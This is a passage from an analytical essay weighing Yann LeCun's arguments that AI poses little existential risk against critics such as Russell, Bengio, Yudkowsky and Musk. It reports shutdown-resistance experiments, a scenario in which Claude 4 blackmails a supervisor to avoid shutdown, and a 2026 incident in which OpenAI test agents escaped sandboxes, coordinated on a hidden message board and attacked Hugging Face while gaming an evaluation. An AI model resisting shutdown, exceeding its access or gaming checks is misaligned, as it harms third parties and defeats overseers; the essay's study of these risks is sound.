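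LeCun also argued that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with climate change, which nobody designed and which he said many people consider an existential or near-existential threat. LeCun replied to another of Russell's points that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. This description was fair in 2019 but does not fit agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

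Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability that people can give machines the right values, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. He was guessing at their attitude and did not claim to know their estimates. If every failure led to catastrophe, that remaining 0.1 percent would be ten times the 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe that people now attribute to LeCun.

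### Yudkowsky and the Munk Debate

In 2023 LeCun defended the same position against Eliezer Yudkowsky on Twitter. He wrote that until somebody had a semi-credible design for such a machine, they were "discussing the sex of angels", a phrase he had also used in the 2019 exchange. He added that, at worst, developers would fail to make the machines safe and so would not deploy them. Elsewhere he wrote that intelligent systems would have to be "specifically designed" to take over. This is the strongest form of premise 3, and Russell's robot example had already shown its flaw.

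LeCun also compared AI to corporations, which he regards as superhuman entities that societies keep in check through law. Yudkowsky doubted that corporations were superhuman in the way that matters. He was not sure that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. A large company can do far more work than one person, but its best idea may be no better than its cleverest employee's. If so, the success of corporate law is little evidence that people could control a machine that can think of plans no human would.

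Later that year, on 22 June, LeCun argued his case before a live audience in Toronto. He and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023), while Tegmark and Bengio supported it. Von Wendt, who openly supports the motion, summarises each speaker's arguments in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023).

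LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. Mitchell thought that superhuman AI was not possible in the foreseeable future and that AI had no will of its own. LeCun thought that it was possible, though important elements were still missing, and that people would make it docile. According to von Wendt, he also suggested that intelligence is generally beneficial. That would support his conclusion, but it is hard to reconcile with premise 2, which implies that intelligence does not supply any goals, including good ones.

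Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion that AI posed an existential threat and 33 percent opposed it. Afterwards the split was 64 to 36, according to official figures that a reader quoted beneath von Wendt's post, which had first given 61 to 39. Munk Debates declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners because of the 3-point swing. But the voting system had broken down, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied, so the swing may only reflect who did.

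The figure of under 0.01 percent probably also comes from this debate. According to von Wendt, LeCun said the risk was as small as that of being wiped out by an asteroid. Whoever turned that remark into a percentage did not use Tegmark's estimate of the asteroid risk, which a commenter recalled as 1 in 100 million, or 10,000 times lower than 0.01 percent.

The two sides partly talked past each other. Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, compares them to people discussing fires in a city. An outside observer can say fire is not much of a threat, because the fire department and building rules keep it from spreading. The fire chief has to treat it as a serious threat every day. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes's main disagreement with LeCun is about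 whether the machine LeCun hopes to build would be subservient. Byrnes thinks it would pursue its own interests with no regard for people.

Tegmark had another argument, which does not depend on what machines want. In his interview with The Hub before the debate, he said that companies that refuse to put AI in charge will lose out to companies that do, and that the same will happen to armies and governments. Humans could lose control through this competition even if all of LeCun's premises were true and every machine were perfectly obedient and had no wish for power. Musk expects a similar future.

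### Do current models resist being shut down?

When LeCun and Russell argued in 2019, they had no machines to test their claims on. Researchers have since run experiments on language models, and Thorstad reviews two of those experiments.

In 2026 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

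The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, it still resisted 67 percent of the time. When they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, it resisted 2 percent of the time.

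A Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models suspected that the instructions still didn't make clear that a model had to keep running the command that fetched problems in order to shut itself down. When the team explained this to three leading models, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped out. A model with a survival instinct should have resisted more when told this. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that these systems have no such instinct, at least in this task.

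Russell's argument does not require a survival instinct, though. It roughly predicts the first set of results, because the researchers had given the models a task that a shutdown would have interrupted. Nobody had asked the models to stay switched on, so the experiment counts against premise 3 if the premise means that machines have only the drives that people *intend* them to have. If the premise also covers drives that people produce by accident while training a model to complete tasks, it still holds but is no longer reassuring.

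The later results partly support LeCun's other claim, that a simple safeguard can override such a subgoal. One sentence was almost enough for GPT-5 and o3, but for Grok 4 the researchers had to try stronger wording until they found some that nearly worked. An instruction in a prompt is a weaker safeguard than a term in the objective that a designer trains into the machine, so LeCun could fairly say that the experiment did not test his proposal.

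The experiment provides little evidence for or against the claim that the wish for power is separate from intelligence, even though the most capable models resisted the most. A model has to understand the warning and find a way around the script before it can resist, so a more capable model might resist more often without being any more determined to keep running.

Thorstad doubts that the study is much evidence of catastrophic risk. It covers a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, most of the problem behavior came from one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions removed much of the effect. He also doubts that instrumental convergence itself is much reason to expect catastrophe. A machine may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, can conflict with staying switched on. An existential catastrophe would also set back most goals. The step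 from the coffee robot to human extinction assumes that the machine gives human welfare no weight, or so little that its other goals outweigh it.

These are good reasons not to infer from a mathematics test that AI will cause human extinction. They do less to support LeCun's argument that competent people will not leave out safeguards. If one model from a large developer ignores a plain request to shut down, that counts against his claim, even if the other twelve comply.

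In the other experiment, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is closer to the example of the coffee robot's button, because the model acted against the person who could switch it off. But the researchers had supplied both the threat of shutdown and the means of blackmail, and one fictional scenario cannot show how often a model would do this in other situations.

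LeCun can accept all these results without giving up his view of future machines. He told The Hub in 2023 that language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that within five years they would disappear and be replaced by systems that are easier to control, such as the objective-driven AI he proposes. On this reading, premise 3 describes a machine that nobody had yet built. LeCun acknowledged this in the same interview, saying that he had a potential solution, that "we don't know if it works", and that he was not worried.

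## LeCun's argument that control is ordinary engineering

LeCun thinks that even if some machines did acquire a reason to resist people, engineers could control them, as they do other dangerous machines. He makes four claims. Language models will never reach human-level intelligence, so the danger is distant. Progress is too gradual for a dangerous system to take anyone by surprise. Engineers make AI safe by refining it, as they did jet engines. And the objective-driven machines he wants to build in place of language models will be controllable by design. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tested much of this argument in practice.

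### Are language models a dead end?

A language model learns mainly by predicting text, and LeCun thinks that much of what people know about the world never gets into text. In his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he points out that babies learn within months, mostly by watching, that objects fall and do not vanish. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast causes a skid. LeCun attributes this difference to people's world model, a mental model of how the world works, which lets them foresee the skid without trying it. He argues that a machine without one will do badly in any situation that its training did not cover.

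He has not softened this view. In January 2026 he said that language models would never achieve humanlike intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that month that current systems were "nowhere near" human level. Hassabis's claim is weaker because it leaves open that better language models might reach that level.

LeCun's forecasts about language models have not gone well so far. In June 2023 he predicted that they would be a passing fad, according to Fortune (2023). His five-year bet with The Hub that they would disappear runs until mid-2028, but at the start of 2026 all the leading AI systems still relied on them. In the 2022 paper he called designing and training world models arguably the main obstacle to real progress in AI for decades to come. Language models have since improved a great deal without the kind of world model he proposed. He conceded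 part of this in Seoul in October 2026, when he said that current AI merely reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, as 박 reported.

LeCun's longer-term record is better. In the 1980s he argued that artificial neural networks could imitate the brain, an idea that people mocked for decades before it became the basis of modern AI, according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. That is a reason to be patient with him, though his success came from backing a neglected method, and he now predicts that a successful one will stop working.

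Even if LeCun is right about language models, the danger is distant only if a system needs human-level intelligence to be dangerous. His exception for software development weakens that argument, because breaking into computers is largely a matter of software. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack programs. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated what happened with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation set up a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work and kept the operation going for days. Two months earlier LeCun had called AI tools "still not very good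 at reasoning", according to the trade publication Capacity.

The attack is also evidence for his low opinion of their reasoning. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their answers, because they wrongly expected it to check for cheating. They already had answers that would have passed, and the attack did not improve their scores. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to help read the records, and it made mistakes that they thought a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided.

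So the agents did damage despite reasoning badly, and in this case the bad reasoning was part of the cause. LeCun can fairly answer that breaking into a company is much less serious than taking over the world. His doubts about language models are a reason to think that takeover is distant, but they offer little reassurance about lesser losses of control.

### Could a dangerous AI appear suddenly?

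LeCun's second claim is that gradual progress rules out a sudden takeover. He is responding to the fear that somebody will create a superintelligent AI by accident and lose control of it before anyone notices. He called that scenario "just preposterous" in 2023, Fortune reported. If he is right, developers will see many weaker and visibly faulty systems before they see a dangerous one, and each one will give them a chance to correct the design.

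Progress can be gradual and still fast. Something that doubles every four months is 64 times as large after two years. Developers also have to notice and understand the early faults, which OpenAI did not do in 2026.

Warnings came before the attack on Hugging Face, as LeCun's argument predicts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a message for others on 12 May, during training, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team's repair incidentally wiped out the agents' message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. OpenAI restarted its tests, the agents built a new board by 8 July, and the attack began a few days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before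 Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

LeCun blames the incident on poor human oversight, and these facts support him. But they also change his claim. If gradual progress protects people only when somebody is paying attention, a dangerous surprise is possible, though good oversight can prevent it.

Behaviour can also change much faster than ability. Wijk and colleagues report that 53 agents posted more than 1,100 messages within three hours of the first message on the new board. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. No model became more intelligent that day, but one agent found a way in and told the others, and they dropped what they were doing to join it. Someone who had measured each agent's ability separately would not have predicted this.

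### The jet engine comparison

LeCun said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building a jet, given proper safety standards. Engineers ran jet engines on test stands, studied the ones that failed and changed the design until failures became rare. Nobody had proved from first principles that the engines would be safe. LeCun expects developers to make AI safe in the same way. As an example, he said they can fine-tune a language model (train it further) so that it does not give dangerous answers.

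This method works only if someone is left to learn from each failure. An air crash may kill several hundred people, but investigators can examine the wreckage and airlines can ground every aircraft of the same type. After an AI takeover, there might be nobody able to correct the mistake.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that engineers must learn from n serious failures before AI becomes reliable, and that each has a probability q of being one from which humanity can't recover. If the failures are independent, the probability of surviving them all is

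(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1 percent and there are 50 failures, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. That leaves about a 40 percent chance of disaster, even though each failure looked fairly safe. To keep the total risk under the 0.01 percent that people attribute to LeCun, q would have to be below about one in 500,000.

Yoshua Bengio argues that catastrophes such as extinction are so bad that even a 1 percent chance is unacceptable, according to Fortune (2025). LeCun could agree and still say that the real chance is far smaller, because his jet engine comparison concerns the size of the risk rather than how much risk is acceptable.

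LeCun responds to the problem of unsurvivable failures by arguing that failures should happen in tests. According to Fortune, he said in 2023 that people "are not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they have not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. This is a good but incomplete answer. Jet engines break on test stands, where they hurt nobody, and if every disastrous fault in an AI showed up first in a sandbox, q would be close to zero.

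But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test at the time. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. Unlike a jet engine on a test stand, an AI agent can look for a way out, so the sandbox has to get stronger as the agent gets more capable. Engineers may learn that the sandbox was too weak only after an agent has escaped.

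### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun wants to replace language models with a machine whose every action passes a safety check. The 2022 paper describes the machine's parts. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2023) calls such systems "objective-driven AI".

The machine has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensors. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module then scores each predicted state by what LeCun calls the machine's "discomfort". The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which sets up the rest of the system for the current task.

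Let s[0] be the current state and a[t] the action at step t. The world model predicts each new state from the one before:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

The actor searches for the actions a[0], a[1], …, a[T−1] that give the lowest total cost:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).

The machine carries out only the first action or the first few, looks at the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers call this model-predictive control and have predicted the results of actions in this way since the 1950s. LeCun's machine differs in that it learns its world model and part of its cost function from data.

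The cost of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

IC is the intrinsic cost, a weighted sum of terms that the designers hard-wire:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s).

TC is the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs so that the machine doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. A guardrail is an intrinsic cost term that becomes large in states the designers want the machine to avoid. LeCun's examples include a high cost for wielding dangerous tools and a cost that makes human pain unpleasant to the machine. He insists that learning must never alter the intrinsic cost, because the machine's behaviour could then drift.

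Take a hospital robot that has to deliver medicine to a ward. Each minute costs 1, and a guardrail adds 10 if the robot bumps into someone. The short corridor takes two minutes, but there is a patient in the way, and the world model predicts a collision. The long corridor takes five minutes and is empty. The costs are

short corridor: 2 + 10 = 12

long corridor: 5.

The robot takes the long corridor because it predicted the consequences of its plans and the guardrail ruled out the bad one. Nobody had to train it to avoid that patient or write a rule about that corridor. This is an advantage over a language model, whose aims are spread through billions of learned numbers that nobody can read. Engineers can look at the cost terms of LeCun's machine and see what they penalise.

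According to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that the main concern of present AI systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not human well-being. LeCun's design can at least include human well-being as a term in its cost function. Its designers would still have to write that term correctly, and the hospital robot shows how they could get it wrong.

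Suppose the robot can also set off the fire alarm. The patient leaves, the short corridor is clear, and the delivery takes three minutes with no collision. This plan has a cost of 3, lower than that of the long corridor, so the robot sets off the alarm and evacuates the hospital to save two minutes. Every module has worked properly. As with Russell's coffee robot, the penalty covered only what the designers had thought of, and a planner that compares enough plans will tend to find one that exploits something they left out.

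A guardrail checks predicted states, so even a perfect one fails when the prediction is wrong. If the world model fails to recognise a patient lying on the floor, it predicts no collision, the short corridor's predicted cost is 2, and the robot runs into the patient. LeCun lists several sources of error: the world is partly random, the machine does not observe all of it, and the world model has limited training data and computing power. He adds that prediction is especially hard when other intelligent agents are present, some perhaps hostile. People who might want to switch the machine off are agents of this kind.

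Uncertainty causes trouble even when the machine accounts for it. If the chance of a collision in the short corridor is p, the expected cost of taking it is 2 + 10p, which is less than 5 whenever p is below 0.3. With a 20 percent chance of a collision, the robot takes the short corridor and hits someone on one trip in five. If the penalty is raised to 1,000, the robot takes the short corridor only when the chance of a collision is below 0.3 percent. No finite penalty reduces the accepted risk to zero, and a rule against any risk would prevent the robot from leaving its charging point.

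Considering more plans can make a machine more likely to choose a harmful one. If 10,000 of the possible plans are harmful and the world model mistakes one in 1,000 of them for harmless, ten harmful plans will look safe. If harmful plans also tend to be quicker, the plan with the lowest predicted cost may well be one of those ten. A machine that considered only a handful of plans would probably never come across any of the ten.

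The constant replanning in LeCun's design partly addresses this problem. The robot looks again after each step, so it may notice the patient on the floor before the robot gets there. Replanning helps with mistakes that become visible in time, but much less with an action that nobody can undo.

Two details of the paper weaken the phrase "by construction". First, the guardrail terms are fixed, but the configurator adjusts their weights, u₁ to uₖ, to suit the task. A guardrail with a weight of zero would have no effect. Designers could presumably fix the weights of the safety terms, though this would make the system less flexible. Second, planning is slow, so LeCun has the machine train a fast policy to imitate its own plans. When the machine acts on that policy, it uses neither the world model nor the cost function, so the guardrails don't apply. A designer could require full planning for risky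 actions if the machine could identify them in advance.

The paper is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's other arguments. In 2019 he told Russell that people would correct a bad objective once they saw its effects, but in the paper he writes that the intrinsic cost must not be open to "external modifications". He may mean only that outsiders should not be able to tamper with it, in which case the designers could still replace it between versions. He also argues that machines have no survival instinct unless people build one in, yet in the paper he suggests building in hunger, pain and "instinctive fears" so that a robot protects itself.

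The guarantee therefore covers less than LeCun's language suggests. The machine will choose the plan with the lowest predicted cost, but whether that plan is safe depends on the cost terms and the predictions, and nobody yet knows how to get either right. This doesn't show that objective-driven AI would be less safe than a language model, and for many tasks it may be safer.

### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

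LeCun attributes the Hugging Face attack to leaky sandboxes and agents that followed their orders. He also called such incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). If he is right, the attack was an ordinary security failure and is weak evidence about whether people can control AI.

There is no sign that the agents wanted power or meant harm. OpenAI said they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported in July. This fits LeCun's view that machines have no natural wish to dominate.

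The claim that the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked is wrong if it refers to their instructions. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was told to attack a particular program through one specified flaw, and that any other approach would fail. The investigators also found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. The agents joined in because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help one another. A few refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". OpenAI also describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the tasks it gave them.

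LeCun's claim is closer to the truth if "asked" means "rewarded". OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. Many of the test's tasks were also impossible to solve in the permitted way, which gave persistent agents a reason to look for another. But this reading matches Hinton and Russell's worry that a machine will pursue what its training rewarded instead of what its makers meant. Even on this reading, "exactly" is too strong, because some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

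The sandboxes did leak, and OpenAI's account also supports LeCun's view of prevention. The company had not applied its usual safeguards to these tests and was not monitoring the models' reasoning during them. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later test, giving the model the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get cut its tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

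Those results may make the safeguards look better than they are, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when there are many agents. Applied evenly to the 700 attackers, it would have left seven, and one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others. Researchers say that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI seems to agree, since it is both strengthening its sandboxes and training models to stop when a task turns out to be impossible.

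Neither report is fully independent, since OpenAI was investigating itself in one and had some control over the other. The outside investigators took no payment, but they had only six days on the premises, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they relied on AI to read most of the records. These limits cast more doubt on the details of the agents' motives than on the wording of their instructions, and that wording is enough to refute the literal version of LeCun's claim.

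LeCun is still right that known measures would probably have prevented the attack. But in 2019 and 2023 he was confident because he thought developers were too competent to leave out safeguards, and he now says that many of them do not understand basic security. If he is right about that too, control may be ordinary engineering that the companies building the most powerful systems fail to do.

### Regulatory capture and open weights

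LeCun worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules so that smaller rivals cannot compete, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). He thinks warnings from Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contribute to this by frightening the public into demanding strict rules that large companies can afford to follow and start-ups can't. Capacity reported that his advice in May 2026 was "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have an interest in making their products seem powerful.

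The worry is reasonable, because companies do sometimes use safety rules in this way, but it is a weak argument about the size of the danger. Hinton and Bengio give similar warnings, and neither runs a company that such rules would protect. LeCun also has an interest, since expensive rules would hurt newcomers like AMI Labs. He also calls the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable for the industry. A company could accept bad publicity in exchange for favourable rules, but accepting that harm makes it a little more likely that its leaders believe the warnings. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run, at what it described as significant cost. That is more than a publicity campaign requires, although the company also had a reputation to repair.

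His jet engine comparison creates a further problem for his argument here. Aviation authorities certify an engine before it carries passengers, and the manufacturer does not choose the standard. Only a few companies make large jet engines, partly because developing and certifying one costs so much. Aviation therefore combines strict rules, a high level of safety and a concentrated industry. If AI also needs "proper safety standards", somebody will have to set them, and the danger of capture is more a reason to design them carefully than to do without them.

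LeCun favors open weights as a way to prevent concentration of control over AI. Developers release a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. He argued for openness throughout his later years at Meta, which released open-weight models while he worked there. He expects many independent researchers to find and fix more faults than one company's staff, and he believes no small group of companies should control a technology everyone depends on.

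The Hugging Face investigation offers some support for this. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model that did most of the attacking and had to rely on the records OpenAI gave them. If the weights had been public, any laboratory could have tried to reproduce the behaviour and test a remedy.

But several of the safeguards that would have helped were instructions, filters and monitors outside the model, which OpenAI could add because it controlled the computers running it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave these out. They can also undo safety training, since fine-tuning can teach a model to comply with dangerous requests as well as to refuse them. Unlike an airline, which can ground its jets, the developer cannot recall the copies if a serious fault comes to light.

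LeCun's usual answer is that defenders will have equally powerful AI. Openness helps them get it but does not ensure that they act in time. The agents had already taken some private data when Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, two days after they broke in and six days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm. For a model that can do only limited harm, the benefits of outside scrutiny could easily outweigh that kind of loss. The case for openness gets weaker as models become more capable, because a release is permanent and the refinement LeCun relies on works only if people can correct their mistakes.

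## Musk's reasons for fearing AI and for building it

LeCun gives many reasons for his estimate of the risk but has never put it into figures. Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent began as agreement with Hinton's, and he has never published a derivation of his figures. Taking a number from an expert is reasonable, and most people learn about most risks that way, but Musk did not derive his number from his own reasons, which might support a higher or lower one.

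### What Musk is afraid of

In interviews, Musk repeatedly says that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that nobody can reliably control a system far more intelligent than people. He believes that what happens to people will then depend on the system's values, and that its makers may give it bad ones.

The five-year forecast is the shakiest of these. Musk gave it to The Economist in July 2026, and in February he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel "five or six years". He did not explain how one adds up intelligence, but he spoke to Patel of "petawatts of intelligence", which suggests that he measures it by electrical power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the brains of 8.2 billion people together use

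20 W × 8.2 billion ≈ 164 gigawatts.

In the same interview, he predicted that in five years at least a few hundred gigawatts of AI would go into space every year. If that happened, AI would pass humanity on this measure almost at once, so his forecast about intelligence may be only as reliable as the launch schedule. The blogger thezvi (2026), who went through the interview point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thinks a timeline from Musk "means nothing". Musk also predicted that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within three years, and traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of that at 19 percent.

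Power use is also a poor measure of ability. Enough mediocre chatbots could use more power than every human brain and still be unable to outwit one person. Musk's comparison of people with chimpanzees depends on how well each mind thinks, not on how many minds there are. Still, his other beliefs would be just as worrying if AI passed human intelligence in 2050 instead of 2031.

Musk told Patel that if machine intelligence exceeded human intelligence by a million times, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". If intelligence is measured by power consumption, that would take 164 petawatts, roughly the power of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. In July he made nearly the same claim about 2036, when the gap would presumably be far smaller. The chimpanzee comparison also leaves out the advantage people have in designing AI, choosing what it learns and testing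 it before release, none of which chimpanzees did with humans.

LeCun relies on that advantage, but it shrinks when designers don't understand what they have made. Musk gave an interview after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, he cited the attack on Hugging Face and argued that sufficiently advanced models could escape their restrictions. His example of a bad outcome was an AI that takes control of military systems and orders the launch of a nuclear weapon.

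If people lose control of AI, its values will matter a great deal, but they may not determine everything that happens. Several AIs with different values could fight over resources, and people could die in a war that none of the AIs wanted. Musk's reasoning works best if one system dominates or if all the powerful systems have similar values.

Musk's belief that makers may give an AI bad values has the most support. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, about "the magic genie problem", which is that stories about wish-granting genies usually end badly (Fortune, 2023). Russell's coffee robot raises the same problem.

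These beliefs put some limits on what Musk's number can mean. If extinction comes only through loss of control, then

P(annihilation) = P(people lose control) × P(the AI's values lead to extinction, if they do).

The last factor is about 21 percent (0.15 ÷ 0.70) under the illustrative figures used earlier, which were a 70 percent chance that people are no longer in charge in 2036 and a 15 percent chance that AI has killed everyone. Musk would therefore have to be almost 80 percent confident that machines nobody controls would let people live. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him that people could not control a superintelligence, but they think nobody knows how to give it good values and conclude that everyone would die. So Musk's relative optimism depends on having a way to give a superintelligence good values.

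### Truth-seeking AI and HAL 9000

Musk proposes truth-seeking AI, which developers would train to value truth and curiosity, expecting those values to lead it to preserve humanity. When he presented xAI in July 2023, he said the plan was to build "a good AGI" whose purpose was to understand the universe, according to Fortune (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In January 2026 he said on the podcast Moonshots that truth would keep an AI from going insane and that curiosity would lead it to foster any form of sentience. He also wanted it to have a sense of beauty.

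Musk prefers curiosity to morality as an AI's goal because anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his explanation sympathetically but points out that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal for everyone, though indirectly.

He also worried that an AI taught to be good could become the opposite. People call this the Waluigi effect, after the evil double of the video-game character Luigi. The essay finds little evidence for it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against praising Nazis, and in the author's experience it refuses to. If the effect were real, an AI taught to be curious could also flip and prefer moon rocks to people.

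Musk uses HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to argue that developers should not make an AI lie. In his telling, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith but not to let them know what it was, so it concluded that it had to deliver them dead. He thinks developers could drive an AI insane if they make it "politically correct", so that it says things it doesn't believe, or give it contradictory axioms.

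HAL's orders were deadly because neither gave any weight to the astronauts' lives, though conflicting demands can cause trouble too, as OpenAI found when it gave its agents tasks they could not solve in the permitted way. According to thezvi, the story is about a machine that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted, which is Musk's own genie problem. Even if HAL had a single order, to reach the monolith, and told the crew everything, it would still have a reason to kill them if they voted to turn back, and it could truthfully tell them its plan beforehand.

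### Would a curious AI keep people alive and free?

Musk relies on an AI's curiosity to protect people, since truthfulness alone would not. He reasons that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know what becomes of humanity. He told Patel that Mars is "kind of boring" because it has only rocks, while Earth has people. He concludes that the AI would rather watch humanity grow than wipe it out.

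Patel objected that rocks are the wrong comparison, because an AI able to wipe out humanity could also replace it with something more interesting than people. Musk answered that the AI would gain almost nothing by doing so, perhaps a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, and would lose everything it could have learned by watching humanity develop.

This is his best argument, and a rough calculation strengthens it. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with machines throughout the solar system could leave the whole planet to people and give up almost nothing. Even a slight interest in people might be enough to save them. But no AI will start with control of the solar system. While it is confined to Earth, people are using land and electricity that it could use, and they might switch it off. Musk's argument applies only if humanity survives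 that period. His point about identical robots is weaker because, as Patel pointed out, an AI that wanted variety could build a million different kinds of robot.

An AI that finds people interesting might still harm them. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* points out that the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and study the rest in simulation, if that took fewer resources. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns. An observer usually learns less from each additional year of watching the same thing, so curiosity gives an AI little reason to keep people happy indefinitely.

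"Interesting" may also mean something different to a machine. One natural way to define it is by information content, meaning how hard a thing is to predict. By a well-known estimate from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, each letter of ordinary English carries about 1 bit of information, because a reader can often guess what comes next. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

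By this measure, a page of random letters is more than four times as interesting as a page of Shakespeare. An AI that had learned to value information in this sense might behave well for years and then prefer to replace people with noise. The essay describes its own version of this example as exaggerated but suggests that most formal definitions of curiosity probably have a similar flaw.

When Patel brought up chimpanzees, Musk replied that humans could exterminate them but had set up protected zones instead. Chimpanzees are an awkward example for him, since they are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. Scientists who found them interesting kept them in laboratories and infected them with hepatitis. Many people who protect chimpanzees do it because they care about them, which is a different motive from curiosity.

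Musk does not really claim that people would be free. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once said humans would be pet Labradors at best, and he replied that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures". He told Patel that he wanted humans to be "along for the ride". His model of a good future is Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly intelligent machines look after a civilisation of comfortable people. Even that future is "pretty dystopian" to thezvi, partly because most human lives in it make no difference to anything.

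In the Economist interview, Musk asked for more than curiosity. He said developers should try to make sure that AI "cares about humanity" and wants people to be happy and prosper. An AI like that probably would protect people. But those are moral values, so developers would again have to decide whose morality to choose, which the focus on curiosity was meant to avoid.

### Does training for truth produce an AI that values truth?

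xAI would first have to make a curious AI, and developers cannot simply write a goal into a language model. They reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, and many different goals can produce the behaviour they reward. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by discovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune, but has really learned to want certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it destroys the solar system so that nothing is left to be uncertain about. It adds that other AI companies face this problem just as much.

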